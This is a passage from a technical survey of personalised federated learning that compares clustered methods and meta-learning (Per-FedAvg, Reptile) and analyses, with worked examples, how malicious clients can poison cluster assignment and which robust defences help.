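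These angles reflect the appearance of images rather than their meaning. The smallest angle between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was only 6 degrees, although one contains animals and vehicles and the other house numbers. It was 66 degrees between CIFAR-10 and USPS, a set of handwritten digits. As Vahidian and colleagues describe them, the vectors also don't depend on labels, so clients that label the same images differently, as in the tests of CFL and FL+HC, would probably end up in one cluster. *FMCL* (2026) proposes signatures that take classes into account, based on the outputs of a large pretrained model.

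### Belonging to several clusters

CFL, FL+HC, IFCA and PACFL put each client in exactly one cluster, so clients in different clusters can't learn from each other after the split. Marfoq and colleagues allow partial membership. In their method, **FedEM**, all clients train $M$ shared models, called components, and client $i$ combines the components' predictions with its own weights:

$$h_i(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_{im}\,h_m(x)$$

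The weights $\pi_{im}$ are positive or zero and add up to 1. If one of a client's weights is 1, the client belongs to a single cluster, as before.

In each round, the client first estimates what share of each of its examples to attribute to each component. This share is proportional to $\pi_{im}e^{-\ell_m}$, where $\ell_m$ is the component's loss on the example. If a client weights two components equally and their losses on a photograph are 0.2 and 1.6, their shares are 0.80 and 0.20. The client averages these shares over all its examples to get its new weights. It then trains each component, weighting each example by that component's share of it, and returns all $M$ components to the server for averaging.

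The client does not share its weights. A new client can compute weights for the trained components without further training. But the method needs about $M$ times as much computation and traffic as FedAvg, or three times as much in the main experiments.

### What the server can check

The methods differ in how much of the assignment the server carries out itself:

| Method | What the client reports | What the server can check | Is the assignment revised? | What sets the number of clusters |
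|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFL | its update | the grouping, but not whether the update reflects real data | groups may split again but don't merge | thresholds for splitting |
| FL+HC | its update | the same as for CFL | no | a distance threshold |
| IFCA | its chosen cluster and trained model | not the choice, which depends on private data | every time the client takes part | the operator, in advance |
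| PACFL | a few vectors, then its trained model | the grouping, but not whether the vectors describe the client's data | no | a distance threshold |
| FedEM | all $M$ trained components | not the weights, which stay with the client | every round | the operator, in advance |

No server in the table can verify a client's report. *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the robustness of such clustering schemes as largely unexplored.

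CFL and FL+HC also require the server to see each client's update separately, which rules out the usual secure aggregation. Sattler and colleagues suggest that clients all reorder their parameters in the same secret way before sending them, since this leaves the updates' lengths and the cosines between them unchanged. This protection would fail if any client shared the ordering with the server. IFCA needs only a sum for each cluster, but a client's choice of cluster can itself be sensitive. *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that lets clients keep this choice private, though their overhead grows with the number of clusters.

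### Gains over one global model

In their own papers, all five methods beat a single model. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | Data | Clients | One model | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFL | CIFAR-10, labels permuted in four ways | 20 | about 20 | nearly 60 |
| FL+HC | MNIST, a different pair of labels swapped in each of four groups | 100 | at most 80 | about 99 |
| IFCA | MNIST, images rotated by four angles | 4,800 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
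| IFCA | CIFAR-10, images rotated by two angles | 200 | 77.9 | 81.5 |
| PACFL | images from four datasets, one per client | about 100 | 63.7 | 77.8 |
| FedEM | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.4 | 80 | 78.2 | 84.3 |

The largest gains came when clients' data conflicted, so that no single model could do well for all of them. The gain was smaller for rotated digits, which a single model can in principle learn. CFL also improved a language model for 20 clients that each held news articles on one of four topics. Perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, fell from 42 to below 36.

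Most of these experiments used data with distinct groups built in. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, clustering helped little. Briggs and colleagues ran FL+HC in 15 settings with 367 writers. Twelve ended with accuracy between 74 and 78 percent, about the same as FedAvg or slightly worse, but the other three ended at 32, 17 and 5 percent. With 539 writers, Marfoq and colleagues measured 78.6 percent for FedAvg, 73.5 for CFL and 79.9 for FedEM. CFL also lowered the accuracy that 90 percent of clients exceeded, from 63.9 percent with FedAvg to 55.1 percent.

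This contradicts the claim by Sattler and colleagues that CFL never does worse than FedAvg. They reason that the server can return to the common model if a split lowers accuracy, but their algorithm doesn't check whether it does.

Vahidian and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because it includes clients that trained alone. There were 100 clients, of which 10 percent took part in each round. In the first three rows, each client had a fifth of the classes:

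| Data | Alone | FedAvg | CFL | IFCA | PACFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.3 | 53.7 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| SVHN | 79.7 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Four datasets | 55.1 | 63.7 | 61.2 | 76.8 | 77.8 |

On CIFAR-10, PACFL beat FedAvg by almost 40 points but beat clients training on their own by only 10. Each client had to distinguish only two classes, which is fairly easy without help, and FedAvg did no better than chance. Comparing PACFL only with FedAvg therefore overstates the benefit of clustering.

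IFCA reached 76.8 percent on the four datasets with four clusters but only 70.3 percent with two, so having the right number of clusters mattered far more than choosing PACFL over IFCA. PACFL doesn't remove this problem, because someone still has to choose $\beta$, and the useful range differed between datasets. CFL's poor results may be due to client sampling. CFL compares updates from all members of a group, and Marfoq and colleagues found it unclear how to adapt it to rounds in which only some members take part.

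### The cost of small clusters

Smaller clusters fit their members more closely but learn from less data. Suppose there are two groups of $c$ households, with $n$ temperature records per household. Records vary around the group's preferred temperature with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two preferences differ by $d$ degrees. If each group has its own model, the expected squared error of the learned temperature is $\sigma^2/(cn)$. A shared model has twice the data but misses each preference by $d/2$, so its error is

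$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2cn}+\frac{d^2}{4}$$

Sharing is therefore better when

$$d<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{cn}}$$

With one household per group, 12 records per household and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, sharing is better if the preferences differ by less than about 0.8 degrees. With ten households per group, the limit falls to about 0.26 degrees. Vahidian and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they lowered $\beta$ until every client had its own cluster. Accuracy fell to the level of clients training alone, and some sharing gave higher accuracy on all four datasets they tested.

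IFCA has the further problem of finding small clusters in the first place. For linear models, the main term in the error bound is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{p}\sqrt{\frac{D}{Nn}}$$

where $p$ is the smallest cluster's share of the clients, $D$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of clients, $n$ the number of examples each client uses per step and $\sigma$ the noise in the data. If the smallest share falls from 50 to 5 percent, this term grows tenfold. If the server knew the clusters from the start, the best achievable error would grow only about threefold, since it depends on $1/\sqrt p$. The gap may partly reflect a loose proof, but clients that choose the wrong cluster do more damage to a small one, because fewer correct members offset their updates. The same applies to malicious clients that join it deliberately.

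## Attacks on cluster assignment and on small clusters

A malicious client in a clustered system trains with fewer others, so it can directly harm fewer of them, but it makes up a larger share of its cluster than it would of the whole system. It can also attack how clients are grouped. If this leads the server to put honest clients with conflicting data in one cluster, their honest updates harm the model they share.

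### A larger share of a smaller group

Suppose 1,000 honest clients form 20 clusters of 50, and an attacker controls ten more clients, about 1 percent of the total. If all ten join one cluster, they are ten of its 60 members, or 17 percent. In general, $f$ malicious clients among $h$ honest ones make up a share of

$$\frac{f}{h+f}$$

How the attacker distributes its ten clients determines how many honest clients it reaches and how much weight it has among them:

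| Where the ten malicious clients go | Malicious share | Honest clients exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, no clusters | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| One in each of ten clusters | 2.0% | 500 |
| Five in each of two clusters | 9.1% | 100 |
| All in one cluster with 50 honest members | 16.7% | 50 |
| All in one cluster with 8 honest members | 55.6% | 8 |

In every row, the malicious share multiplied by the number of exposed clients is less than ten, the number of attackers. By this measure, clustering concentrates the attacker's influence without increasing it. But harm isn't proportional to the malicious share. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) names the proportion of malicious clients as a key factor in the success of data poisoning. By concentrating its clients in one cluster, an attacker with 1 percent of all clients gets close to the 20 percent malicious share that many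 experiments assume.

An operator who sets a defence by the malicious share of all clients will therefore set it too low. Suppose the 50 honest members of a cluster each send 1 and the ten malicious members each send −19. The operator expects 1 percent of clients to be malicious and, to be safe, uses a trimmed mean that drops 5 percent of the values from each end. This removes three values from each end, and the remaining 47 honest and seven malicious values average −1.6. The trimmed mean would have to drop at least a sixth of the values from each end to return 1, which is also the median of all 60 values.

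In the cluster with eight honest members, the median returns −19, because the attackers supply ten of the 18 values. *MUDGUARD* (2025) points out that most robust systems share this weakness, though FLTrust does not. A server could set a minimum cluster size, but ten attackers would make a cluster of eight look like one of 18. A minimum size would also deny clients with rare data a model of their own.

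Random selection can give attackers a temporary majority even in a larger cluster. If the server draws five of the 60 members each round, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 3 percent of rounds. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) reports that backdoor success rose abruptly in rounds where this happened.

Joining a particular cluster is easiest in IFCA, where each client reports its chosen cluster to the server. In CFL, FL+HC and PACFL, a malicious client has to send an update or data summary that resembles those of its targets. An attacker may not know which cluster is smallest, so the last row of the table describes a worst case. FedEM confines attacks less than the other methods because every client helps train every component, so a malicious client can reach all the others. Honest clients can reduce the weight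 of a component that performs badly on their data.

*BoBa* (2024) groups clients only to detect backdoors, and it selects each group's members partly at random so that attackers are less likely to dominate a group. Personalised clustering can't do the same, because each client needs to train with others whose data resemble its own.

### Making honest clients harm each other

In FL+HC, the server merges clusters whose updates are close together. Suppose the shared heating model is set to 19 degrees. Thirty households want 18 and each send an update of −1, while ten want 22 and each send +3. The server merges two clusters if their nearest members are at most 2.5 apart. These two groups are 4 apart, so they stay separate and get the models they want.

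Now a malicious client sends an update of +1. This update is 2 away from each group, so the server joins all 41 clients into one cluster. Their model stays at about 19, which suits neither group. The malicious update itself barely changes the average. Even if the server later removes the malicious client, the model stays at about 19, because FL+HC doesn't revise its clusters.

Robust aggregation doesn't repair this damage. After the malicious client is removed, the median of the 40 honest preferences is 18, which leaves the ten households four degrees too cold instead of three. The median works as intended, but the server is applying it to clients that should not share a model.

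In IFCA, honest clients choose their own cluster, so an attacker can't directly move them with a false report, but it can change the models they choose from. Suppose the two heating models have settled at 18 and 22, and a malicious client joins the ten households in the second cluster. If the server takes a plain average, the malicious client can move that cluster's model to 12. The first model, at 18, then suits the ten households better, so they switch to the first cluster and its model rises to 19.

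The attack has now harmed 30 households in a cluster that the attacker never joined. The ten households won't return even if the attacker leaves, because 19 is still closer to 22 than 12 is. Here a median would have prevented this, because the ten honest members of the second cluster outnumbered the attacker before anyone switched.

### Measured attacks on FL+HC and PACFL

Vo and colleagues designed two attacks of this kind, **Cluster-U-M** and **Cluster-U-D**, and tested them on FL+HC and PACFL at small and large scales. Both are untargeted and have two steps:

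1. Cluster poisoning causes the server to group clients whose training data come from different distributions.
2. The attack then exploits client drift, the tendency of such clients to pull a shared model in different directions. It widens the gap between the model that would suit each client best and the average of its group.

The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses or anything about the honest clients. The strongest attacks on FedDistill assume much more knowledge, so these results are a better guide to what an ordinary participant could do.

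The attacks harmed up to 54 percent of clients and reduced accuracy by up to 48 percent, though these two maxima did not necessarily occur together. An attacker controlling 0.1 percent of clients still harmed about 4 percent of all clients. In a system of 1,000 clients, one malicious client would harm about 40 others, or most of a cluster of 50.

Vo and colleagues also tested two defences: FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes on clean data, and FLAME, which identifies a large group of similar updates. With FL+HC, the attacks still harmed up to 38 percent of clients, whose accuracy fell by 18 to 38 percent. A likely reason is that both defences are designed to detect updates that don't fit, but in a badly formed cluster, honest updates don't fit each other either. Discarding the malicious updates also leaves the wrong clients grouped together.

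FL+HC and PACFL assign each client to a cluster only once, so a single false signal has a lasting effect. The figures may not apply to IFCA or FedEM, whose clients repeatedly reassess which models fit their data.

### Backdoors from clients that belong in the cluster

An attacker whose data resemble its targets' data may not need to mislead the server. *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2025) tested whether several clustering methods would separate clients with a backdoor from similar clients without one.

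Their CIFAR-10 experiment had 15 clients in three equal groups. One group held clean images from the first five classes, and another held images from the last five. The malicious group also held images from the first five classes, but with a small coloured patch in the corner whose colour correlated with the class. A model trained on these images can learn to rely on the patch. The researchers then measured the clean group's accuracy on ordinary images and on images with the patch altered to cause a wrong answer.

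A second experiment used MNIST and 30 clients. Some had purple digits, some had green digits of uniform brightness, and the malicious ones had green digits whose brightness depended on the digit. The clean clients' accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, manipulated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFL | 98.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 39.9 |
| PACFL | 95.6 | 81.6 | 97.7 | 84.6 |
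| IFCA | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 77.7 |
| EMD-CFL | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |

EMD-CFL, the paper's own method, was the only one that separated the malicious clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The others failed even though they were given the correct number of clusters or thresholds tuned to match it.

Zhang, Williams and Toni score each clustering by its agreement with the true groups, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a random grouping. PACFL and IFCA failed, both scoring 0.53 on CIFAR-10. This is the score for a clustering that separates the last five classes correctly but puts the clean and malicious clients together in one cluster, where half of the ten members would be malicious.

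The choice was reasonable by the two methods' own criteria, since the two groups had nearly the same pictures with the same labels. CFL scored 0 on CIFAR-10 and lost the most accuracy. Poor clustering doesn't always let a backdoor succeed, however. On MNIST, IFCA's clusters were again wrong, but manipulating the images lowered its clean clients' accuracy by less than half a point.

EMD-CFL compares clients by their embeddings, the internal representations that a network computes before it predicts a class. The server measures how much one client's distribution of embeddings would have to change to match another's, called the earth mover's distance, and groups clients if this distance is small. The coloured patch changes the embeddings enough to reveal the malicious clients.

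The experiment tested this protection against malicious clients that differed from the others only in their training data. Clients compute the embeddings themselves, so malicious ones could also send false embeddings, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then. Each pair of clients must also exchange the part of their models that computes embeddings, which is why the researchers recommend the method for systems with tens of clients. A third of the clients in the experiment were malicious, which is a large share for a group of that size.

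### Isolating attackers in a cluster of their own

Clustering can let an attacker crowd into a small cluster, but it can also isolate malicious clients. If their updates differ from honest ones, the server may put them in a separate cluster, where they can harm only each other. *Federated Learning*, a web page from Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute that lists the CFL papers among its publications, claims that CFL reliably detects malicious clients this way and removes them from training.

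CFL's splitting rule shows how this could happen. Suppose nine honest clients send an update of 1 and a malicious client sends −9. The average is zero, so training has stalled, but the individual updates are still large, which is CFL's signal to split the group. The server separates the attacker because its update points in the opposite direction from the others, and the nine honest clients resume training. Sending −900 would not help the attacker join them, because CFL compares only the directions of updates.

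This defence is attractive partly because the server doesn't have to decide which cluster is malicious. Each cluster keeps its own model, so honest clients could in principle recover even if they were outnumbered, which isn't possible with median-based rules.

CFL can isolate attackers only if their updates look different from those of honest clients. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiment, it did not separate the malicious clients. CFL also splits a group only after the average update has become small, so attackers can do harm before then, and their own updates affect when the split happens. To separate attackers, the server relies on clients' updates, which are also what assignment attacks manipulate, and attackers control the updates they send.

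### A robust average inside each cluster

A more direct defence applies a robust rule within every cluster. In *Robust clustered federated learning against malicious agents*, Ngoh, Pal Majumder and Lingjie (2024) consider clients that misreport their cluster as well as their updates, and take the median of each parameter within a cluster. They prove that plain averaging inside clusters fails to converge under attack, and report that their method converges quickly to high accuracy.

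In *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, Tao, Yang and Kulkarni (2023) work out the conditions in more detail. Their **Byzantine-robust IFCA** works like IFCA, except that clients return gradients and the server combines each cluster's gradients using a median or trimmed mean. Malicious clients may report any cluster and send any values in place of their gradients.

Their proof needs much the same conditions as the one for IFCA, including a bowl-shaped loss, well-placed starting models and clearly separated clusters.

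The proof adds a limit on the number of attackers, based on the worst case in which they all join the smallest cluster. Let $\alpha$ be the malicious share of all clients, $p$ the smallest cluster's share and $\beta$ the fraction that the trimmed mean drops from each end. When clients have enough data, the condition is approximately

$$\frac{4\alpha}{p}\le\beta<\frac12$$

The factor of 4 comes from honest clients' mistakes in choosing a cluster. The proof guarantees only that at least a quarter of the smallest cluster's honest members choose correctly, and there must be fewer than half as many attackers as that. For 50 honest members, this means 12 or 13 guaranteed correct choices and at most six attackers. The ten attackers in the earlier example exceed this limit, although they make up only 17 percent of that cluster. If every honest client chose correctly, a well-set trimmed mean could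 tolerate far more attackers, so the limit is low partly because the proof is conservative.

The resulting error bound also grows when a cluster is small. For the trimmed mean with $\beta$ set in proportion to $4\alpha/p$, it is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\alpha D}{p\sqrt n}+\frac{D}{\sqrt{pNn}}$$

where $D$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of clients and $n$ the smallest number of examples held by any honest client. The first term reflects the attackers' effect and depends on $\alpha/p$. With ten attackers and 1,000 honest clients, this ratio is 0.01 if there is one cluster and 0.2 if there are 20 equal ones, so the term is 20 times larger.

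Tao and colleagues tested their method on simulated data for linear models, with 5 percent of clients malicious and 2 to 15 clusters. Both robust versions generally recovered the true parameters more accurately than IFCA with plain averaging. All methods became less accurate as the number of clusters grew.

In these tests, the malicious clients chose clusters by their loss, as honest clients do, so the tests did not cover the proof's worst case, in which they all join one cluster. With ten clusters, there were 20 malicious clients in total and 38 honest ones per cluster. If all 20 had joined the same cluster, they would have made up 34 percent of it. The trimmed mean dropped only 5 percent of the values from each end, or at most three of the 58, so most of the attackers' values would have remained.

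Tao and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one meant to make the assignment itself robust. In the earlier method, each client first trains a model alone. The server then clusters these models with a version of k-means that discards outliers, and finally trains each cluster using a trimmed mean. This method was the most accurate when the models had 20 or 50 parameters but the least accurate when they had many more, because the clustering then worked badly. It also can't correct clustering mistakes later. The largest models tested had 500 parameters, so the results don't suggest that the method would work for neural networks with millions.

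Byzantine-robust IFCA therefore tolerates clients that misreport their own cluster, within the limits of its proof. It can also stop attackers from moving a model far enough to drive honest members away. It doesn't protect FL+HC or PACFL, because there the server groups honest clients using signals that attackers can distort, and a median applied after grouping is too late to prevent wrong assignments.

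### Checking updates against clean data

EBS-CFL, the protocol by Li and colleagues that hides clients' choice of cluster, also includes a defence against poisoning. It combines IFCA with FLTrust's comparison. The server collects a small clean dataset and uses it to compute its own update $g_0$ for each cluster. For each client that chose the cluster, it computes the cosine $c_i$ between the client's update $g_i$ and $g_0$, then combines the updates as follows:

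$$g=\frac{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)\,\dfrac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i \max(0,c_i)}$$

The server gives no weight to an update that points away from its own. It rescales the others to the length of its own update and weights them by their cosine similarity to it. In a cluster with eight honest and ten malicious members, this can help where a median fails. If the honest updates have a cosine of 0.8 and the malicious ones 0.2, the attackers hold 24 percent of the weight, compared with 56 percent under equal weighting. If the malicious updates also reach 0.8, the attackers' share returns to 56 percent.

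Clients encode their updates and choice of cluster so that the server can apply this formula without seeing either. The server can check that clients have scaled their updates correctly and have not tampered with the encoding. The scheme needs another trustworthy party, a key distribution centre, to create and hand out the keys.

Li and colleagues tested the defence with 40 percent of clients malicious. In one attack the malicious clients swapped labels, and in another, called Sine, they sent updates designed to pass similarity checks. Final accuracy, in percent, was:

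| Method | Swapped labels, Dirichlet 0.1 | Sine, Dirichlet 0.1 | Swapped labels, Dirichlet 0.9 | Sine, Dirichlet 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38.8 | 12.8 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| IFCA | 48.2 | 12.3 | 49.6 | 41.5 |
| FLTrust | 49.5 | 47.3 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| EBS-CFL | 62.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 66.7 |

Clustering alone did not protect against Sine, since IFCA did slightly worse than FedAvg in both settings. EBS-CFL did best throughout, but little of its lead over FLTrust came from better resistance to attack. Based on the published measures of each attack's impact, at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FLTrust would have reached about 53 percent without the label attack and EBS-CFL about 64 percent. EBS-CFL therefore led by about 12 points without the attack and 13 points under it. Most of this lead probably comes from training several models instead of one.

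In both attacks, the malicious clients corrupt their data or updates rather than target the cluster assignment. The comparison doesn't include attacks in which they crowd into the smallest cluster or try to drive out its honest members. The check offers some protection against such attacks, because the server compares each client's update with its own update for the cluster the client has named. But the server needs clean examples suited to every cluster, and these are hard to get if the clusters label the same images differently. Hiding clients' choices also weakens security, because the server can't see when a client switches clusters or when a group of clients moves together.

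## How meta-learning trains a shared starting point

A clustered system must decide which clients belong together, and attackers can exploit that decision. Meta-learning avoids that decision by giving every client the same starting model, which each client then fits to its own data with a few training steps. A client could also fine-tune an ordinary FedAvg model this way, but meta-learning chooses the starting model by how well the model performs after those steps.

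### Minimising the loss after adaptation

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) proposed **MAML** for learning many small tasks on one computer. One task might be to distinguish five kinds of animal after seeing one picture of each, and the next might use five other kinds. In federated learning, each client takes the place of a task.

Let $f_i(w)$ be client $i$'s loss with parameters $w$, and $\nabla f_i(w)$ its gradient. Ordinary training looks for a low average of $f_i(w)$. MAML instead assumes that each client will take a gradient step of size $a$, and minimises the average loss after that step:

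$$F(w)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\big(w-a\nabla f_i(w)\big)$$

To minimise $F$ by gradient descent, we need to know how moving the starting point changes each adapted model. Suppose $w$ shifts by a small amount $\delta$. The client's gradient then changes by about $\nabla^2 f_i(w)\,\delta$, where $\nabla^2 f_i$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The adapted parameters therefore shift by

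$$\delta-a\nabla^2 f_i(w)\,\delta=\big(I-a\nabla^2 f_i(w)\big)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient of $F$ is the average over clients of

$$\big(I-a\nabla^2 f_i(w)\big)\;\nabla f_i\big(w-a\nabla f_i(w)\big)$$

The right-hand factor is the ordinary gradient, computed at the adapted parameters. The left-hand factor corrects for the part of any shift in the starting point that adaptation would undo.

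The benefit is greatest when tasks contradict each other. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) consider tasks that each require fitting a different sine wave from a few points. Because the waves have random phases, they average to zero at every point, so a model trained on all the tasks together learns to predict zero. A meta-learned model also predicts roughly zero at first, but its internal features let it fit a particular wave after a few training steps.

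Finn and colleagues tested MAML on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, using tasks with five classes that the model had not seen in training. With one example per class, MAML reached 48.7 percent accuracy, compared with 28.9 percent for a model trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned. With five examples per class, the figures were 63.1 and 49.8 percent. Clients in a federated system usually have more in common than these tasks, because a label such as "cat" has the same meaning across clients. Ordinary training should therefore already give them useful features, leaving less for meta-learning to add.

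### One round of Per-FedAvg

**Per-FedAvg**, which Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, introduced, applies MAML's objective to federated learning. The server sends $w$ to a random group of clients, as in FedAvg. Each client then repeats these steps several times:

1. It takes a trial step on one batch of its data, reaching $\tilde w=w-a\nabla f_i(w)$.
2. It computes the gradient at $\tilde w$ on a second batch.
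3. It multiplies this gradient by $I-a\nabla^2 f_i(w)$, estimating the Hessian on a third batch.
4. It discards $\tilde w$ and updates $w$ using the result of step 3, with a separate learning rate.

The client sends its final $w$ to the server, which averages the versions it receives. After training, each client takes an adaptation step of size $a$ and keeps the result as its personalised model. New clients that took no part in training can do the same.

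Clients and the server exchange as much data as in FedAvg. The server needs only the average of the clients' parameters, so it can use secure aggregation, unlike in KT-pFL or CFL. But it can't check whether a client followed the training steps or made up its parameters. Adaptation doesn't reliably undo the damage, since Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* that planted behaviour largely survived fine-tuning on clean data.

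Fallah and colleagues prove that Per-FedAvg approaches a point where the gradient of $F$ is small, even if the losses have several minima. Their error bound grows as clients' data differ more. As with the guarantee for FedDistill, a small gradient doesn't ensure an accurate model.

### A worked example with two clients

Suppose a model has one parameter, and each client's loss is

$$f_i(w)=\tfrac12 h_i(w-c_i)^2$$

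Client $i$ does best at $w=c_i$, and $h_i$ determines how steeply its loss rises on either side. Client one has $h=1$ and $c=0$, and client two has $h=5$ and $c=10$. The average loss is lowest where their gradients cancel:

$$w+5(w-10)=0,\qquad w=\frac{50}{6}=8.33$$

Now let each client take one step of size 0.1. Its distance from $c_i$ shrinks by a factor of $1-0.1h_i$, which is 0.9 for client one and 0.5 for client two. The average loss after the step is

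$$\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac12\times0.81\,w^2+\tfrac12\times1.25\,(w-10)^2\Big)$$

because $1\times0.9^2=0.81$ and $5\times0.5^2=1.25$. This is lowest at

$$w=\frac{12.5}{0.81+1.25}=6.07$$

The best starting point has moved towards client one, because client one adapts more slowly. Its loss is shallow, so its gradient is small and one step covers only a tenth of the distance to its minimum. Client two can start further away because one step covers half the distance. If both losses were equally steep, the starting point would not move.

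The losses from each starting point are:

| Starting point | Average before the step | Client one after | Client two after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.33 | 20.8 | 28.1 | 1.7 | 14.9 |
| 6.07 | 28.5 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 12.3 |

Lowering the average loss after adaptation raises client two's loss from 1.7 to 9.7. The average loss before adaptation also rises, which matters for clients that have no data of their own and must use the starting point as it is.

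### Avoiding the Hessian

For the 11-million-parameter network in the earlier traffic calculation, the Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries. A client needs only the product of this matrix with one vector, but even that takes extra computation. Fallah and colleagues tested two approximations.

The **first-order version** drops the factor $I-a\nabla^2 f_i(w)$ and uses the gradient at $\tilde w$ directly. It accounts for where each client ends up after adapting, but not for how moving the starting point would change that. In the example, it settles at 7.35, where $0.9w+2.5(w-10)=0$. This is between the minimum of the average loss and the best starting point.

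The **Hessian-free version** keeps the factor but estimates the product from two ordinary gradients. If $v$ is the gradient at $\tilde w$ and $\epsilon$ is a small number, then

$$\nabla^2 f_i(w)\,v\approx\frac{\nabla f_i(w+\epsilon v)-\nabla f_i(w-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}$$

In the example, this is exact, so the method reaches 6.07. It needs four gradients per local step, compared with two for the first-order version and one for FedAvg.

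Finn and colleagues found that the first-order version of MAML did almost as well as the full one on MiniImagenet, with accuracies of 48.1 percent given one example per class and 63.2 percent given five. It also sped up the network computation by about a third. They suggest that common neural networks are nearly linear over short distances, so their second derivatives are often close to zero.

The approximation can fail badly when the adaptation step is large. If $a$ is 0.3 in the example, client two overshoots 10, moving from 6 to 12. Following the gradient at 12 would move it back down. The first-order version applies that gradient to the starting point, which pushes it away from 10. The full version multiplies the gradient by $1-0.3\times5=-0.5$, which reverses its direction and moves the starting point towards 10. For any $a$ above about 0.23, the first-order version doesn't settle. The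 convergence proof for Per-FedAvg requires $a$ to be at most 1 divided by the largest curvature, or 0.2 here.

Fallah and colleagues compared both versions with FedAvg on a small network. There were 50 clients, a fifth of which took part in each of 1,000 rounds. Half held equal numbers of images from five classes, while the others held mostly images from one of the remaining five. Every method, including FedAvg, got one adaptation step before testing. Accuracy in percent was:

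| Data | Local steps per round | $a$ | FedAvg, adapted | First-order | Hessian-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.01 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.01 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.001 | 40.5 | 47.0 | 50.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.001 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.01 | 36.0 | 25.3 | 46.3 |

The Hessian-free version did best in every row, while the first-order version did worse than adapted FedAvg in the last two. When the second group of clients held images from only one class, FedAvg scored 58.6 percent and the first-order version scored 37.7 percent. So although the first-order approximation worked well on MiniImagenet, it is not a safe default for federated learning.

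The size of the Hessian-free version's lead is less certain. MNIST accuracy rose by 9 to 16 points when clients took ten local steps instead of four, so the models were far from fully trained. The table may partly reflect how fast each method learns in a fixed number of rounds. The Hessian-free version also does more computation per step. The paper describes the adaptation step as using test data, which may have raised the scores.

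### Why FedAvg already resembles meta-learning

**Reptile**, the method of Nichol and colleagues, needs neither a Hessian nor separate batches for the trial step. It trains on a task for several steps and then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. With $N$ tasks at a time, the update is

$$w\;\leftarrow\;w+\eta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-w)$$

where $w_i$ is the result of training on task $i$. If $\eta=1$, the new starting point is the plain average of the trained models. Jiang, Konečný and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning*, pointed out that this is FedAvg with equal amounts of data per client.

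They also explain why averaging trained models can produce a good starting point. Suppose each client takes $K$ local steps, and let $g_j$ be the clients' average gradient at step $j$. FedAvg moves the shared model in the direction opposite to

$$g_1+g_2+\dots+g_K$$

The clients compute $g_1$ at the shared model, so it improves that model's performance before any adaptation. They compute $g_2$ after one local step, as first-order MAML does to prepare the model for one step of adaptation. Likewise, $g_3$ prepares the model for two steps, and so on. If the clients take only one local step, just the first term remains, and FedAvg becomes ordinary training on the average loss. Jiang and colleagues caution that adding these gradients isn't the same as minimising the sum of the corresponding objectives.

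Nichol and colleagues analysed the effect for small steps. Besides the ordinary gradient, Reptile's update contains a term that moves the parameters towards values where different batches from the same task give similar gradients. A step on one batch then also helps with the others, so the model learns the task from fewer examples. MAML's update has the same term, with four times as much weight relative to the ordinary gradient.

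In the two-client example, more local training also moves the shared model towards the slower client, as meta-learning does. With one local step of size 0.1 per round, FedAvg settles at 8.33. With two steps it settles at 7.98, with five at 7.03 and with ten at 6.05. Client two almost reaches its own optimum within ten steps and then barely moves, while client one keeps moving towards its own. The ten-step result is close to the best starting point for Per-FedAvg, but this is a coincidence, because with 20 steps FedAvg settles at 5.32.

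Jiang and colleagues tested this on EMNIST with 2,500 writers for training and 900 others for testing personalisation. Five clients took part in each of 500 rounds. The new writers' average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Local passes over the data per round | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | 82.9 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 87.1 |
| 10 | 78.8 | 88.2 |
| 20 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

The models trained with two and 20 passes per round were about equally accurate before adaptation but almost five points apart afterwards. Accuracy before adaptation is therefore a poor guide to how good a starting point is. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap, since clients making 20 passes also did ten times as much training in total.

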